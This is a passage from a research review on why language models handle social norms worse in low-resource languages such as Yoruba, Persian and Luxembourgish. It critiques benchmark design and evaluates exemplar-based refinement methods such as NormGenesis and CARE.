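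Other evidence suggests that models struggle to use in one language what they know in another. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) asked 30 models the same 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63% in English and 66% in French, but 58% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. All six languages have plenty of text, so scarcity alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

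To check whether a model is recalling an answer, Resck and colleagues replaced one word in its step-by-step reasoning with its opposite and looked at whether the answer changed. On knowledge questions, the mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English nine times. On mathematics and logic questions, the figures were 73 and 40. It seems the models could often recall a fact in English and ignore the mistake, but had to rely on their reasoning in Yoruba.

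If what a model learns in one language tends not to transfer to others, that could explain why Yoruba and Persian show opposite gaps. English books and websites may describe Yoruba greetings more fully than the little Yoruba text online does, while taarof appears constantly in Persian conversations and stories. This is a guess, because none of these studies traced where the models learned the norms.

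*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (Nyandwi, Song and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that training a model on millions of questions about pictures of people, places, food and objects from 42 countries also improved its scores in languages that were not in the training data. The average gain in those languages was five points, with 15 points on naming what a picture showed but only two to four on three tests of cultural understanding. Pictures may help to link languages, because a photograph of a shrine is the same in all of them, but a rule about greeting elders has no shared picture to provide that link.

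### Norms that people seldom write down

Children learn many norms when an adult corrects them, so nobody has to write the rules down. For this reason, Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested models on Persian customs and superstitions, such as the taboo on sweeping the floor at night. Seven models averaged 77% on factual questions about Iran and 55% on scenarios that required them to apply a custom. In one scenario, a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon because traditional medicine classes it as a "cold" food.

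The researchers see this as a gap between memorising facts and understanding unwritten rules. But the factual questions also cover history and geography, so the models may simply have learned more about those subjects. A fairer test would present each custom first as a factual question and then in a scenario.

Researchers could compare common and rare topics within one language to check whether a norm is missing because nobody writes about it. Eriksson and colleagues took a step toward this when they found a contrast between kissing and talking. Searching the training text would give more direct evidence, but most companies do not publish it.

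### Feedback from English speakers

Companies fine-tune models on ratings of the models' answers. If most of the raters work in English, the models may learn the manners of English speakers and apply them everywhere. In the taarof study, an automatic classifier marked 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% met Iranian expectations. An American rater would probably approve of a reply that thanks the driver warmly and accepts the free ride, because that is good manners in much of the world.

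The excessive formality in Bangla could have a similar cause, since a cautious model may default to the most respectful form as the safest choice. But neither study separates the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. Bagheri Nezhad cites CARE, a project by Guo and colleagues in which training on native speakers' preferences improved models' cultural awareness. Although this shows that local feedback can help, it doesn't establish that English feedback caused the problem.

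Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be more informative. If the earlier version is more likely to continue a Persian conversation with an offer to pay, and the released version accepts the free ride, fine-tuning probably changed this behavior. If both accept the ride, something other than fine-tuning is the cause.

### Poor tests and poor translations

Sometimes a language appears to lag because the test is flawed. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. When Aji and Cohn reviewed an Indonesian test, they removed or repaired questions that anyone could answer. One was about whether to help or insult the family after a relative's death, and another listed a rocket as a way to get to the local market.

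Translation can also carry over foreign assumptions. Bagheri Nezhad cites research on Global-MMLU, a translated exam benchmark, in which model rankings changed when researchers counted only culturally sensitive questions. Scoring adds further errors. BLEnD's short-answer questions require an exact match after a program adjusts for spelling and word forms, which can penalise correct answers in languages where spelling varies.

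Even technical settings can make a model look ignorant. In the Igbo study, GPT-OSS 20B often used up its 300-token limit on reasoning before answering. Sixty-one per cent of its multiple-choice responses were empty, and the researchers scored them as wrong. It got 97% of the questions it did answer right.

The simplest check is to have several native speakers take the test in both languages. If they also do worse in the local-language version, researchers need to fix the translation before attributing the gap to the model.

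### Luxembourgish, a favourable case

Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers, but it should be an easy language for models to learn. It is close to German, borrows heavily from French and uses the Latin alphabet. Its speakers share much of their culture with their neighbours, and the state maintains dictionaries and spelling rules. Igbo and Yoruba each have at least 50 times as many speakers but fewer Wikipedia articles and less web text, according to *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

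Models still write Luxembourgish less fluently than German or French, and they often confuse it with German. Mislabeled data may be part of the reason. Philippy and colleagues examined three collections that claim to pair English sentences with Luxembourgish translations. In a large sample from CCMatrix, more than 99% of the "Luxembourgish" sentences were in another language, compared with 21% in NLLB and less than 1% in WikiMatrix. Counting sentences without checking their language would therefore greatly overestimate how much Luxembourgish there is.

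Related languages do help when people use them deliberately. Models wrote better Luxembourgish when the examples in the prompt had instructions in English, French or German and answers in Luxembourgish than when both were in Luxembourgish. Philippy and colleagues suggest that Luxembourgish marks a rough upper limit on how much other low-resource languages can gain from transfer, though they call this a theoretical approximation. Their evidence comes from general language tasks, not norms, and languages from similar cultures might help more with norms.

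### Does the lag shrink as models grow?

Larger models usually do better. On Bangla terms of address, Gemma 3 scored 55% with 12 billion parameters and 73% with 27 billion. The gap between English and Yoruba was 34 points for Llama 3.1 8B and nine for GPT-5. But size doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53 points lower in Igbo than in English, while GPT-4o mini scored seven points lower.

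Gaber and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues (a different team from NormDial's), which found that knowledge gaps between languages narrow as models grow. This need not conflict with Gaber and colleagues' results, because they measured the relative value of foreign text, not accuracy. If a model needs 20 native exposures to learn a fact, and a foreign exposure is worth 5.9% of a native one, it needs about 340 foreign exposures. A better model that needs only five native exposures would need about 85 foreign ones. It would learn more facts from foreign text, so the accuracy gap could shrink even if the relative value of foreign text stayed at 5.9%.

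The effect of the amount of text is also hard to separate from other things that make a language difficult for a model. Bagheri Nezhad lists script, vocabulary shared with other languages, how a model splits words into tokens, and differences in grammar. Cultural distance may matter too, as the models' errors on the 90-society survey suggested. GPT-4.1 scored eight points lower on questions about Ecuador in Spanish than in English, even though Spanish is one of the best-resourced languages.

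### A procedure for finding the cause

Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. For the rule about greeting elders, the steps would be:

1. Ask several Yoruba speakers to answer the question in English and in Yoruba. Drop it if they disagree or find it unnatural.
2. Ask the model in English, and say that the people are Yoruba.
3. Ask the same question in Yoruba.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the norm in the prompt: a junior person greets a senior first.
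5. Ask in Yoruba about a well-documented society, for example whether a customer in an American restaurant should leave a tip.
6. Ask in both languages without naming any society.

The pattern of answers points to a likely cause.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both languages, but right in both with the norm supplied | The model never learned the norm, or can't recall it in either language. | Ask for the norm directly, and look for texts that state it. |
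| Right in English and wrong in Yoruba, but right in Yoruba with the norm supplied | The knowledge doesn't carry over from English. | Let the model reason in English, then answer in Yoruba. |
| Right in English, but wrong in Yoruba even with the norm supplied, and wrong about American tipping too | The model doesn't understand Yoruba well enough. | Test basic reading, and train on more and better Yoruba text. |
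| Right in Yoruba and wrong in English | The knowledge is tied to Yoruba, or English prompts bring out English-speaking manners. | Compare the model before and after fine-tuning. |
| Wrong in both languages even with the norm supplied | The answer key is faulty, or a habit overrides the rule. | Recheck the key, then test the model before fine-tuning. |
| Right only when the prompt names the society | The model knows the norm but assumes another society by default. | Give it context about the user, or let it ask. |

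Taarof fits the fourth pattern. The Yoruba results could fit the second or the third, because Gali and colleagues did not supply the norms. In Yoruba, Llama chose the invented rule 38% of the time, up from 5% in English, but it chose the general good-sense answer 9% of the time in both languages. If it had been guessing more often in Yoruba, both wrong answers should have become more common. It may have favoured answers that sounded like local customs, or one letter among the options.

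Supplying the norm can make a question too easy, since the model may only have to repeat the prompt. Some questions should therefore describe situations where the norm does not apply. It also matters whether the model is given the norm or the system has to look it up. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026) describes a system that looks up relevant text before answering BLEnD questions. The system still did much better in high-resource languages, perhaps because there is less text to look up in other languages.

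Naming the society also gives the model a hint that real users may not give. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises BLEnD's design and argues for asking questions such as "What is the nuclear family?" without a linguistic clue to the culture, to see which culture the model defaults to.

These comparisons need more questions than many tests have. If a fifth of the answers change between two conditions, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points with 65 questions and about 5 points with 300. To judge wording as well, native speakers would have to read what the model writes when Ade greets the elder.

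## Using culturally grounded exemplars to narrow the gap

An exemplar is culturally grounded if someone who knows the culture wrote or corrected it. For example, someone who knows Korean offices can show a model a good apology to a company president instead of trying to describe one. Exemplars take little work, since one can guide a model in writing many similar texts. But a better result doesn't show why the exemplar helped, or whether the model now handles the culture any better.

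### What an exemplar can change

Suppose a model keeps writing Korean apologies in which an employee blames another team, and an expert gives it an exemplar in which the employee admits the mistake at once. If the model never learned that excuses annoy a Korean superior, the exemplar supplies the missing norm. If the model could already describe the norm when prompted, the exemplar gets it to apply what it had already learned. If the model's apologies were already appropriate but written in stiff Korean, the exemplar would only fix the style.

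Researchers can tell these explanations apart by testing the same model under several conditions. The table shows what to expect if only one of them is true.

| | Missing norm | Unused norm | Poor style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the norm directly | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Tell the model to mind local manners | No better | Better | Little change |
| Show an exemplar about another norm, such as offering condolences | No better | Perhaps a little better | Better |
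| Show an exemplar about apologies | Better | Better | Better |

Comparing a matching exemplar with no exemplar can't separate the explanations, because they all predict an improvement.

A matching exemplar also gives the model something to copy, so if the exemplar is about wrong sales figures, the test should be about something else, such as a missed delivery. Some test cases should call for different behaviour. For example, when the president asks what caused the error, an employee who only repeats that he is sorry hasn't understood the norm.

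### How NormGenesis refines its drafts

Hong and colleagues use exemplar-based refinement, in which a model rewrites its drafts to match one that an expert has corrected. They refine the description of each scene before GPT-4.1 writes the dialogue, so that a mistake about rank or tone doesn't spread through a dozen turns. For each subnorm, the steps are:

1. A model writes ten scenarios of one or two sentences and expands each into a situation of three to five sentences.
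2. An expert corrects one of the ten.
3. GPT-4.1 rewrites the other nine to match the expert's version.
4. A model judge scores the results and decides whether they need more work.
5. GPT-4.1 rewrites the weak ones again. On average, each draft goes through 1.2 rounds.
6. GPT-4.1 turns each finished situation into a dialogue.

If no draft needed more than two rounds, about a fifth of them went through a second.

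The paper is unclear about how many drafts the experts corrected. Each subnorm has three batches of ten drafts, one batch for each type of dialogue. Correcting one draft per batch would mean 360 corrections per language and 1,080 in total, or 10% of the drafts. But the published algorithm has the expert correct only one draft per subnorm, which would mean 120 per language and 360 in total. Elsewhere, Hong and colleagues describe a small set of exemplars for each of the 12 broad categories, which could mean even fewer.

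Any of these would take a modest amount of work. At ten minutes per correction, one person could correct 360 drafts in about 60 hours, while all 3,600 drafts in a language would take 600 hours.

GPT-4.1 gets the exemplar in the third step, but its prompt also includes instructions to keep the full length, ensure "cultural richness and tone", vary the settings and relationships, and avoid repetition. These instructions might improve a draft even without an exemplar.

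### Most of the measured gain is in fluency

Hong and colleagues scored the scenes from 1 to 5 before and after refinement. Each figure is the average of scores from a model judge and human raters.

| | Draft | Refined | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, language quality | 3.59 | 4.91 | 1.32 | 94% |
| Korean, norm alignment | 4.58 | 4.91 | 0.33 | 78% |
| Chinese, language quality | 3.60 | 4.93 | 1.32 | 95% |
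| Chinese, norm alignment | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.14 | 97% |

Language quality accounts for 80% of the combined gain in Korean and 90% in Chinese. But the drafts already scored so well on norm alignment that no method could have added more than 0.42 points in Korean and 0.15 in Chinese, so these percentages don't show that exemplars are bad at improving norm adherence.

The drafts scored well partly because the prompt for each one stated the subnorm. For example, the prompt included the rule that a Korean employee should apologise without excuses, so the model didn't need prior knowledge of it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an exemplar can supply a missing norm.

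The norm scale is also lenient. Its lowest score is for a text "completely unrelated" to the norm, not for one that breaks it, so a scene about a rude apology could reasonably score 5 because it is about apologies. This would explain how the refined Chinese scenes averaged almost exactly 5 even if some sampled scenes were meant to break the norm.

Several features of the test make the gain in language quality hard to interpret:

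- The judge saw both versions together, with the labels "Initial Text" and "Refined Text". Any reader would expect the refined one to be better.
- Similar scores decided when a draft was finished. Drafts that the judge disliked went back for another round, so the final versions were bound to please it.
- Nobody had GPT-4.1 rewrite the drafts without an exemplar. The paper also doesn't say which model wrote the drafts, so part of the gain could come from a better model replacing a weaker one's work.
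- There are no scores for English before and after refinement. If English scenes improved just as much, the method would make all three languages better without narrowing the gap between them.

A fairer test would show raters the two versions in random order without labels. It would also include versions that GPT-4.1 rewrote using only the instructions, or using an exemplar about a different norm.

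### A late employee, before and after

In one example of a large gain, Li Ming apologizes to his manager, Wang, for being late. The rule is to accept responsibility without making excuses.

| | Draft | Refined version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Li Ming says in broken English that he doesn't "have excuse". | Li Ming tells Manager Wang in Chinese that being late was his responsibility and he has no excuse. |
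| Situation | He doesn't bow. The meeting continues, and people find it weird. | He bows slightly. The meeting continues smoothly, and colleagues note his sincerity. |
| Dialogue | Four turns. He apologises without excuses, and Wang tells him to sit down and not do it again. | Seven turns. He bows, apologises twice and promises to plan ahead. Wang talks about mutual understanding, and a colleague says it has happened to everyone. |

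Li Ming already follows the rule in the draft. Refinement makes the scene longer and warmer, which isn't clearly an improvement when people are waiting to resume a meeting. Many managers would prefer the four-turn draft.

The bow is harder to defend because it contradicts the dataset's rule about Chinese apologies. The paper doesn't say whether an expert or GPT-4.1 wrote the refined version. If GPT-4.1 wrote it, the request for cultural richness may have encouraged the bow. If an expert wrote it, the model could have copied the bow into nine other scenes.

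The change also casts doubt on a third score, which measures how well refinement preserves the original meaning. The Chinese average was 4.87 out of 5, yet in this example refinement turned an employee who doesn't bow into one who does and changed the colleagues' reaction from puzzlement to approval.

The draft scenario and situation are in English instead of Chinese, and the refined versions mix the two languages. If other Chinese scenes are like this, their language scores partly measure how well GPT-4.1 corrects bad English. The draft dialogue is in grammatical Chinese even though the scene it is based on is clumsily written, so the scene scores may exaggerate how much the dialogues improved.

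Other examples show benefits. Zhang Qiang, who also arrives late, blames the traffic and rain in both versions. In the draft, he explains in the language of an official notice that "road traffic conditions" were poor and he was unable to arrive on time. In the refined version, he says more conversationally that the roads were jammed and it suddenly started raining. But he too now bows, whereas in the draft he only lowers his head.

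In Korean, refinement sometimes corrects the behaviour as well as the wording. In the draft, Minsu apologises for the wrong sales figures with a shrug and says that he did look at the data but it just turned out that way. In the refined situation, he accepts the mistake as his own and apologises for starting with an excuse. Changes like this could explain why norm alignment improves more in Korean.

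### The pilot in Malay and Urdu

Hong and colleagues also tried refinement in Malay and Urdu. The scores combine all the criteria, so we can't tell from them whether the language or the adherence to social norms improved.

| | GPT-4o, draft | GPT-4o, refined | People, draft | People, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 3.62 | 4.83 | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| Urdu | 3.22 | 4.78 | 3.17 | 4.22 |

Human ratings rose by 1.67 points in Malay and 1.06 in Urdu, so the improvement doesn't depend only on the model judge. In Malay, human ratings rose even more than GPT-4o's did.

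The human scores probably come from very few ratings. Drafts are scored on two criteria and refined texts on three, the third being whether the text preserves the draft's meaning. If each criterion had three ratings, a draft's average would be a whole number divided by six, and a refined text's a whole number divided by nine. All four human averages fit this pattern (16/6, 39/9, 19/6 and 38/9), which would be unlikely with hundreds of ratings. The draft and refined averages also seem to cover different criteria, so the exact gains mean little.

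The paper doesn't report whether the raters were native speakers of Malay or Urdu. The pilot is a reason to try the method in other languages, but it is too small to show that the method works across very different cultures.

### Do models trained on refined dialogues do better?

Hong and colleagues' automatic comparison with NormDial on everyday conversations also covered Chinese and other models. It used only training dialogues in which everyone follows the norm. The table shows how often the model judge preferred the version trained on NormGenesis.

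| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 56% | 79% |

The advantage was 10 to 23 points larger in Chinese. This could be because refinement mainly helps languages whose drafts are weak, or because NormDial was easier to beat in Chinese, where raters had found its dialogues less natural than its English ones.

In blind tests, native Korean speakers preferred the NormGenesis model to an untuned GPT-4o-mini 68% of the time. Native Chinese speakers preferred NormGenesis 77% of the time, NormDial 18% and the untuned model 5%. If each test covered 100 conversations, as the paper's general procedure suggests, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so chance doesn't explain either result.

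NormDial's dialogues from 2023 are stilted, but GPT-4o-mini was still more popular with raters after training on them (18%) than without tuning. Perhaps training on any dialogues teaches a model to write like a person in conversation instead of an assistant, which could also explain some of the preference for NormGenesis. Hong and colleagues report, though, that some raters liked the untuned model's short, direct replies when the situation called for a quick apology.

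These tests, like the earlier test of repair, compare whole datasets, so they can't isolate the effect of the exemplars. To measure what refinement adds, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on dialogues from the unrefined scenes and another on dialogues from the refined ones.

### Examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting, which puts examples directly into a prompt, is simpler than rewriting a dataset. Hong and colleagues cite work by Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) on this approach in low-resource languages, and argue that it often misses cultural and emotional nuance. They also cite PromptRefine (2025), which selects examples for low-resource Indic languages from collections in related languages. Examples from a related language may help a model with grammar, but speakers of the two languages may follow different social norms.

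The NORMCRAFT experiments directly compare examples with written norms. Zhang and colleagues gave the same small model different kinds of help on two sets of questions and again scored its answers for coverage and faithfulness.

| Added to the question | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 32% | 81% | 17% |
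| Three worked answers | 59% | 36% | 78% | 24% |
| Three norms found by keyword | 51% | 31% | 45% | 14% |
| Three norms found by meaning | 49% | 28% | 50% | 15% |
| Norms generated for the question | 77% | 53% | 82% | 28% |

Worked answers helped a little on SafeWorld. On CultureBank, they made the model's claims more accurate but slightly reduced the number of answers that mentioned a relevant norm. Norms written for each question helped much more.

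Norms retrieved from the training data did not improve performance, and on CultureBank they made it much worse. The researchers searched a collection built from only 610 norms, so the closest match for many questions was probably about another country or another custom. The same problem could affect any system that picks exemplars by similarity. NormGenesis, for example, describes retrieving them by intent, tone and speakers' roles, but a scene can resemble the user's situation in all these ways and still come from a different society.

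Random examples seem to make little difference. *MyCulture* (2025), a test of knowledge about Malaysia, varied the number of its own questions used as examples in the prompt, and the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 barely changed. This makes sense for factual questions, since knowing what people eat at one festival doesn't help a model answer what they wear at another.

Expert examples can make answers worse. *VULCA-Bench* (2026) asked models to critique artworks after showing them expert critiques of art from the same culture. With three examples, DeepSeek-VL2's score for covering the deeper aspects of a work fell from 0.985 to 0.578. GPT-4o also did significantly worse, while two Claude models lost less than 2%. Scores without examples were already between 0.985 and 1, which left almost no room to detect a benefit. The scoring also relies on matching keywords, so it could penalise a model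 for imitating an expert's phrasing.

Clear instructions sometimes achieve much of what examples are meant to. *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice* (Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested formal writing in Bangla, such as a pupil's letter asking the head teacher for leave. Such a letter must use the respectful *apni* for "you" throughout and put the date, subject, greeting and closing in the right order.

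With a simple prompt, Bangla experts rated the output of five mostly larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.15 out of 5 for consistent register. Spelling out the format, without training or examples, raised this score to 3.50 and the score for structure from 1.85 to 4.20. Four small models scored above 4.6 on average after fine-tuning on letters and dialogues from the same collection.

Shuvo and colleagues conclude that culturally specific data matters more than a model's size, citing a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters that beat Gemini on two automatic measures. But in that comparison, Gemini received only the simple prompt. When the prompt specified the format, Gemini scored slightly higher than the small model on one of the two measures, similarity in meaning to a reference text (0.751 to 0.748). The small model still made fewer word-level errors.

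### Training on native speakers' judgements

Examples can also show a model what to avoid. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture, mostly Chinese, Arab and Japanese, and had native speakers rate nine models' answers from 1 to 10. They then trained smaller models on pairs of answers, one rated high and one rated low, to make answers like the better one more likely.

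The table gives scores out of 10 on questions about social norms, before and after training.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.55 → 7.90 | 6.33 → 6.93 | 5.67 → 5.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.48 → 7.66 | 5.44 → 5.55 | 4.13 → 4.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.62 → 5.36 | 2.87 → 3.70 | 2.47 → 2.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.93 → 4.53 | 2.03 → 2.46 | 2.40 → 2.43 |

All 12 scores rose, by an average of about 0.4 points. Each score comes from only 30 questions, so some of the smaller gains may be chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to raise all 12. These results are better evidence than the NormGenesis scores that native speakers' knowledge makes a difference, because Guo and colleagues also trained models on general preference data, and their cultural data worked better even though the general sets were 3 to 17 times larger.

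The researchers report that models that start out weak hardly improve. This is true of Mistral's overall scores but not of the results for norms, where Llama started far behind Gemma and Qwen and gained the most in all three languages. Llama still finished well below their starting scores, so a few thousand good examples didn't make up for a weak model.

Studies disagree on whether to train on one culture at a time. Guo and colleagues found that adding questions about foreign cultures improved scores on the local one, from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arabic. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that models did worse after training on all cultures together than on one, but its tasks also differed between cultures, which made the interference worse. Mixing cultures may be safer when every question has the same format and names the society it concerns.

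*CulFiT* (2025) trained models on critiques that point out what is wrong with an answer about culture. Removing the critiques hurt performance more than removing the non-English training data. This suggests showing a model the faulty draft, the corrected version, and the reason for each change. The NormGenesis prompt shows both versions but doesn't ask the expert to explain the changes.

Models may need different data for fluency and cultural knowledge. *MELLA* (2025) trained models to describe images in eight languages, including Korean, Arabic and Hungarian. Training only on language data produced fluent descriptions with little cultural content, while training only on cultural data added relevant terms but made the writing much worse. Training on both together gave the best balance. Training on one and then the other often made the model lose some of what it had learned from the first.

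A larger cultural dataset doesn't necessarily contain more information about norms. Nyandwi and colleagues generated 22 million picture questions from Wikidata, a database of facts such as where someone was born or what religion a shrine belongs to. Wikidata is a good source for teaching a model to name a shrine, but not for teaching it how to decline a second helping of dinner. Examples of manners still have to come from people, or from records of what people say.

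### Choosing and checking exemplars

An exemplar should come from someone who has been in the situation it shows. A linguist can correct honorifics, but an office worker may know better whether people really apologize at length for arriving five minutes late. When Shuvo and colleagues wrote their own Bangla dialogues and letters, one native speaker drafted each text, another reviewed it, and an outside expert settled disagreements. Disagreements about norms are also worth recording, because one exemplar can't represent both a young employee and a retired manager who would correct the same apology differently.

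Having a model write the exemplars would save time, but they would repeat many of the weaknesses they are meant to correct. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracted cultural knowledge from models and found that it was generally more coherent in English than in local languages, though the local versions sometimes captured finer nuances. A model could therefore help list situations in English, while local people write the exemplars in their own language.

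The norm itself should also come from the society it describes. NormGenesis produced an American rule about not bowing by adapting Korean rules, and borrowing exemplars could cause similar problems. Hong and colleagues suggest sharing exemplars among culturally similar countries, grouped using the World Values Survey. People who agree about religion and family may still apologise differently, so local readers should check every borrowed exemplar.

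No study here establishes how many exemplars are enough. Variety probably matters more than number, because ten examples of an employee apologising to a boss all show the same relationship. A small set for apologies might include a boss apologising to an employee, two friends, a stranger, and a case where an explanation is welcome. Researchers can then compare results with no exemplars, one and three, and add more only if results on new situations keep improving. In languages where the model makes basic grammatical errors, they will probably need training data as well.

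Some checks are easy to automate. The word-ending test that Jeong and colleagues built for Korean could show whether refinement fixes speech levels, separately from whether readers like the result. A program can also detect copying by counting how many new texts share a run of words with the exemplar or the rule. In NormGenesis, the Chinese rule against excuses includes the model apology *zhe ci shi wo de zeren, meiyou renhe jiekou* ("this time it's my responsibility, there is no excuse"). Li Ming's refined scenario repeats it almost word for word, adding only that he was late. One such repetition is fine, but if hundreds of characters use the same sentence, a model trained on these texts will learn it as a formula.

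Detecting stereotypes requires comparing the dialogues with real behaviour. Researchers could ask Chinese speakers what they would say and do after arriving late, before showing them any generated text, and count how many mention a bow. If 2% do but 40% of the refined dialogues contain one, refinement has made the dialogues less Chinese, however fluent they are. To help find the cause, researchers could replace the exemplar with one in which nobody bows. The bows came from the exemplar if they disappear, but if they remain, they came from the model or its instructions, and the expert should say in the prompt that people don't usually bow.
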